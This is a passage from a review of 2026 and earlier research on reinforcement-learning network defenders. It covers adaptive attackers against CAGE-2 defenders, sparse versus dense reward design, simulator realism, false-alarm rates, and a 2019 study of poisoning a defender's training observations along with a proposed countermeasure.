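### An attacker with more skill and more tools

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained new attackers against the Cardiff defender and against KEEP, a more recent defender that can handle networks of different shapes. They also gave some attackers two new tools. One is denial of service, which floods a machine with traffic and can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. If an attacker needs two exploits to reach the critical server, the chance that both go undetected rises from 0.25% to 81%.

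Some attackers trained on the standard CAGE-2 reward. Others trained on a staged reward for progressing from the user subnet to the enterprise subnet and then to the server, after an initial round of flooding if that tool is available. The table gives the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| Defender | Attacker's tools | Scripted attackers | Trained, standard reward | Trained, staged reward |
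|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | Original | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Cardiff | Both new tools | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Denial of service | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| KEEP | Stealthy exploit | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | Both new tools | 0 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The first row matters most for interpreting CAGE-2 scores. The competition winner never let a scripted attacker disrupt the server, but another attacker with the same tools disrupted it two thirds of the time. A tester who trained an attacker on the standard reward would have missed this weakness almost completely.

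KEEP withstood every attacker that had only the original tools, although its average score fell from about −15 against B-line to −42 against the trained attacker. The last two rows suggest that its true worst case is higher than the table shows. An attacker with both new tools could ignore denial of service and do at least as well as one with the stealthy exploit alone, but it scored 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the stealthy exploit alone. The staged reward, which requires the attacker to flood several machines first, may have lowered its score.

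Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mix of the scripted attackers and the new ones. The new attackers' success fell from 0.43 to 0 with denial of service, from 0.71 to 0.08 with the stealthy exploit, and from 0.63 to 0 with both. Penalties against the scripted attackers rose a little, from 15–17 to 18–25. But these results are against attackers KEEP had trained on, and nobody trained a new attacker against the retrained version.

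### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Most network simulators use *dense* rewards, which combine many small penalties at every step. A *sparse* reward arrives only in a few situations, such as when no machine is compromised. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares the two kinds in two simulators. The first is Yawning Titan, a simple simulator set up with chains of 2 to 50 machines. The second is MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE-2 with its bugs fixed.

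They trained 25 defenders per setting and tested each for 1,000 episodes. To compare rewards fairly, they counted compromised machines directly, including any that the attacker took and lost within one step. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step and the average in the worst 5% of cases (a CVaR).

| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
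|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse, positive and negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse, negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense, one penalty per machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Dense, standard | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The positive part of the reward is +1 when no machine is compromised, and in MiniCAGE the attacker must also still be in the user subnet. The negative part is −1 when every machine is compromised or, in MiniCAGE, when the attacker disrupts the critical server. The defender learns poorly from a purely negative reward because it receives that reward less often as it improves.

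Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce more effective and less risky defenders. The Yawning Titan results support both claims. In MiniCAGE, the positive sparse reward gave the best average, but its worst cases were about 50% worse than with the standard reward. Defenders trained with it also let the attacker disrupt the critical server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for the standard reward.

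The same defenders did, however, keep the attacker mostly on user machines. The attacker gained high privileges in the enterprise subnet 1.31 times per episode, against 21.80 with the standard reward. Which defender is better depends on how harmful a disruption is compared with a compromise. Over a 100-step episode, the sparse reward prevents about 12 machine-steps of compromise but adds 0.25 disruptions. If all machines count equally, the standard reward is better whenever one disruption is worse than 48 machine-steps of compromise, which seems likely when the disruption affects a critical server.

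Bates and colleagues also warn that sparse rewards work here partly because every episode begins with a clean network, so the defender receives the reward immediately. In tasks that start far from the goal, an agent might never receive it.

### From the simulator to a real network

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports advice from 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, who met in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good simulator for this work. They complained about "magic" observations, such as a flag showing the defender that a machine is compromised when no real sensor could detect it, and about simulated attackers that are too simple and predictable. They also recommended realistic simulated users, since a defender trained without them may learn to disrupt normal work.

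Turn-taking is another simplification that can have a large effect. In the 50-machine version of Yawning Titan, defenders trained with the combined sparse reward kept the average number of compromised machines at 0.9 when the attacker always moved first and the defender second. When the order varied, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 18.

There is little evidence from outside simulators. Hammar and Stadler did not try their policies on a live network, for safety reasons, and neither did Hammar in the 2026 experiments. The close match between the simulator and the emulated network shows that the fitted alert distributions describe the emulated network well, but not that real users and intruders produce the same alerts. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual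 machines and hardware, but only after a major engineering effort.

**Unknown attack methods.** The exploits in the intrusion-response game were all public by 2017, and Snort has rules for known attacks. If a new method triggers no extra alerts, no threshold on the defender's belief will help. The defender also has little incentive to guard against an intruder who waits for months, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ per 30-second step, harm an hour away counts for 30% of its full value and harm a day away for practically nothing.

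**False alarms.** A day has 2,880 steps, so a defender that stops by mistake in 0.1% of them does so about three times a day. The defender also needs strong evidence when attacks are rare. Suppose an intrusion is under way in one step out of 10,000, and an alert total is 20 times as likely during an intrusion as without one. After seeing that total, the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way is still only 0.2%. Three such totals in a row, if independent, would raise it to 44%.

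The game probably penalizes blocking the gateway without cause too lightly. The penalty is 2, the same as for leaving an intruder alone for one minute. Because the game ends after the block, it adds no penalty for the hours that clients spend without service. An operator would need to put its own figures for lost service into the reward and train again, because the thresholds depend on them.

**Poisoned training.** An attacker may also interfere while the defender is still learning. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of this, on an emulated network of 100 machines. The defender could isolate machines, reconnect them or move a critical server. It monitored the whole network with a detector that caught 90% of compromises. The attacker knew of only about a third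 or a half of the machines and had no access to the defender's neural network.

The attacker trained its own defender on the part of the network it could see, and used this substitute to decide which readings to falsify. At each training step, it could make up to two clean machines look compromised and two compromised ones look clean. It chose the machines that made the right action look worst. When the attacker could see half the network, the best policy without poisoning protected the server and kept 82 of the 100 machines connected. Under the strongest attack, the attacker captured the server in almost every trial. The attack worked against two learning algorithms, although the substitute used only one of them.

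A defender that keeps learning from live alerts could face this kind of interference for as long as it is deployed. Han and colleagues proposed a countermeasure that searches each observation for the few readings that, if reversed, would make the preferred action look best, and reverses them before training. It reduced how often the server was compromised to below 30% of trials on average, even when the defender's estimate of the number of false readings was wrong. With no attack it usually did little harm, but it slowed training considerably because it had to check every machine at every step.
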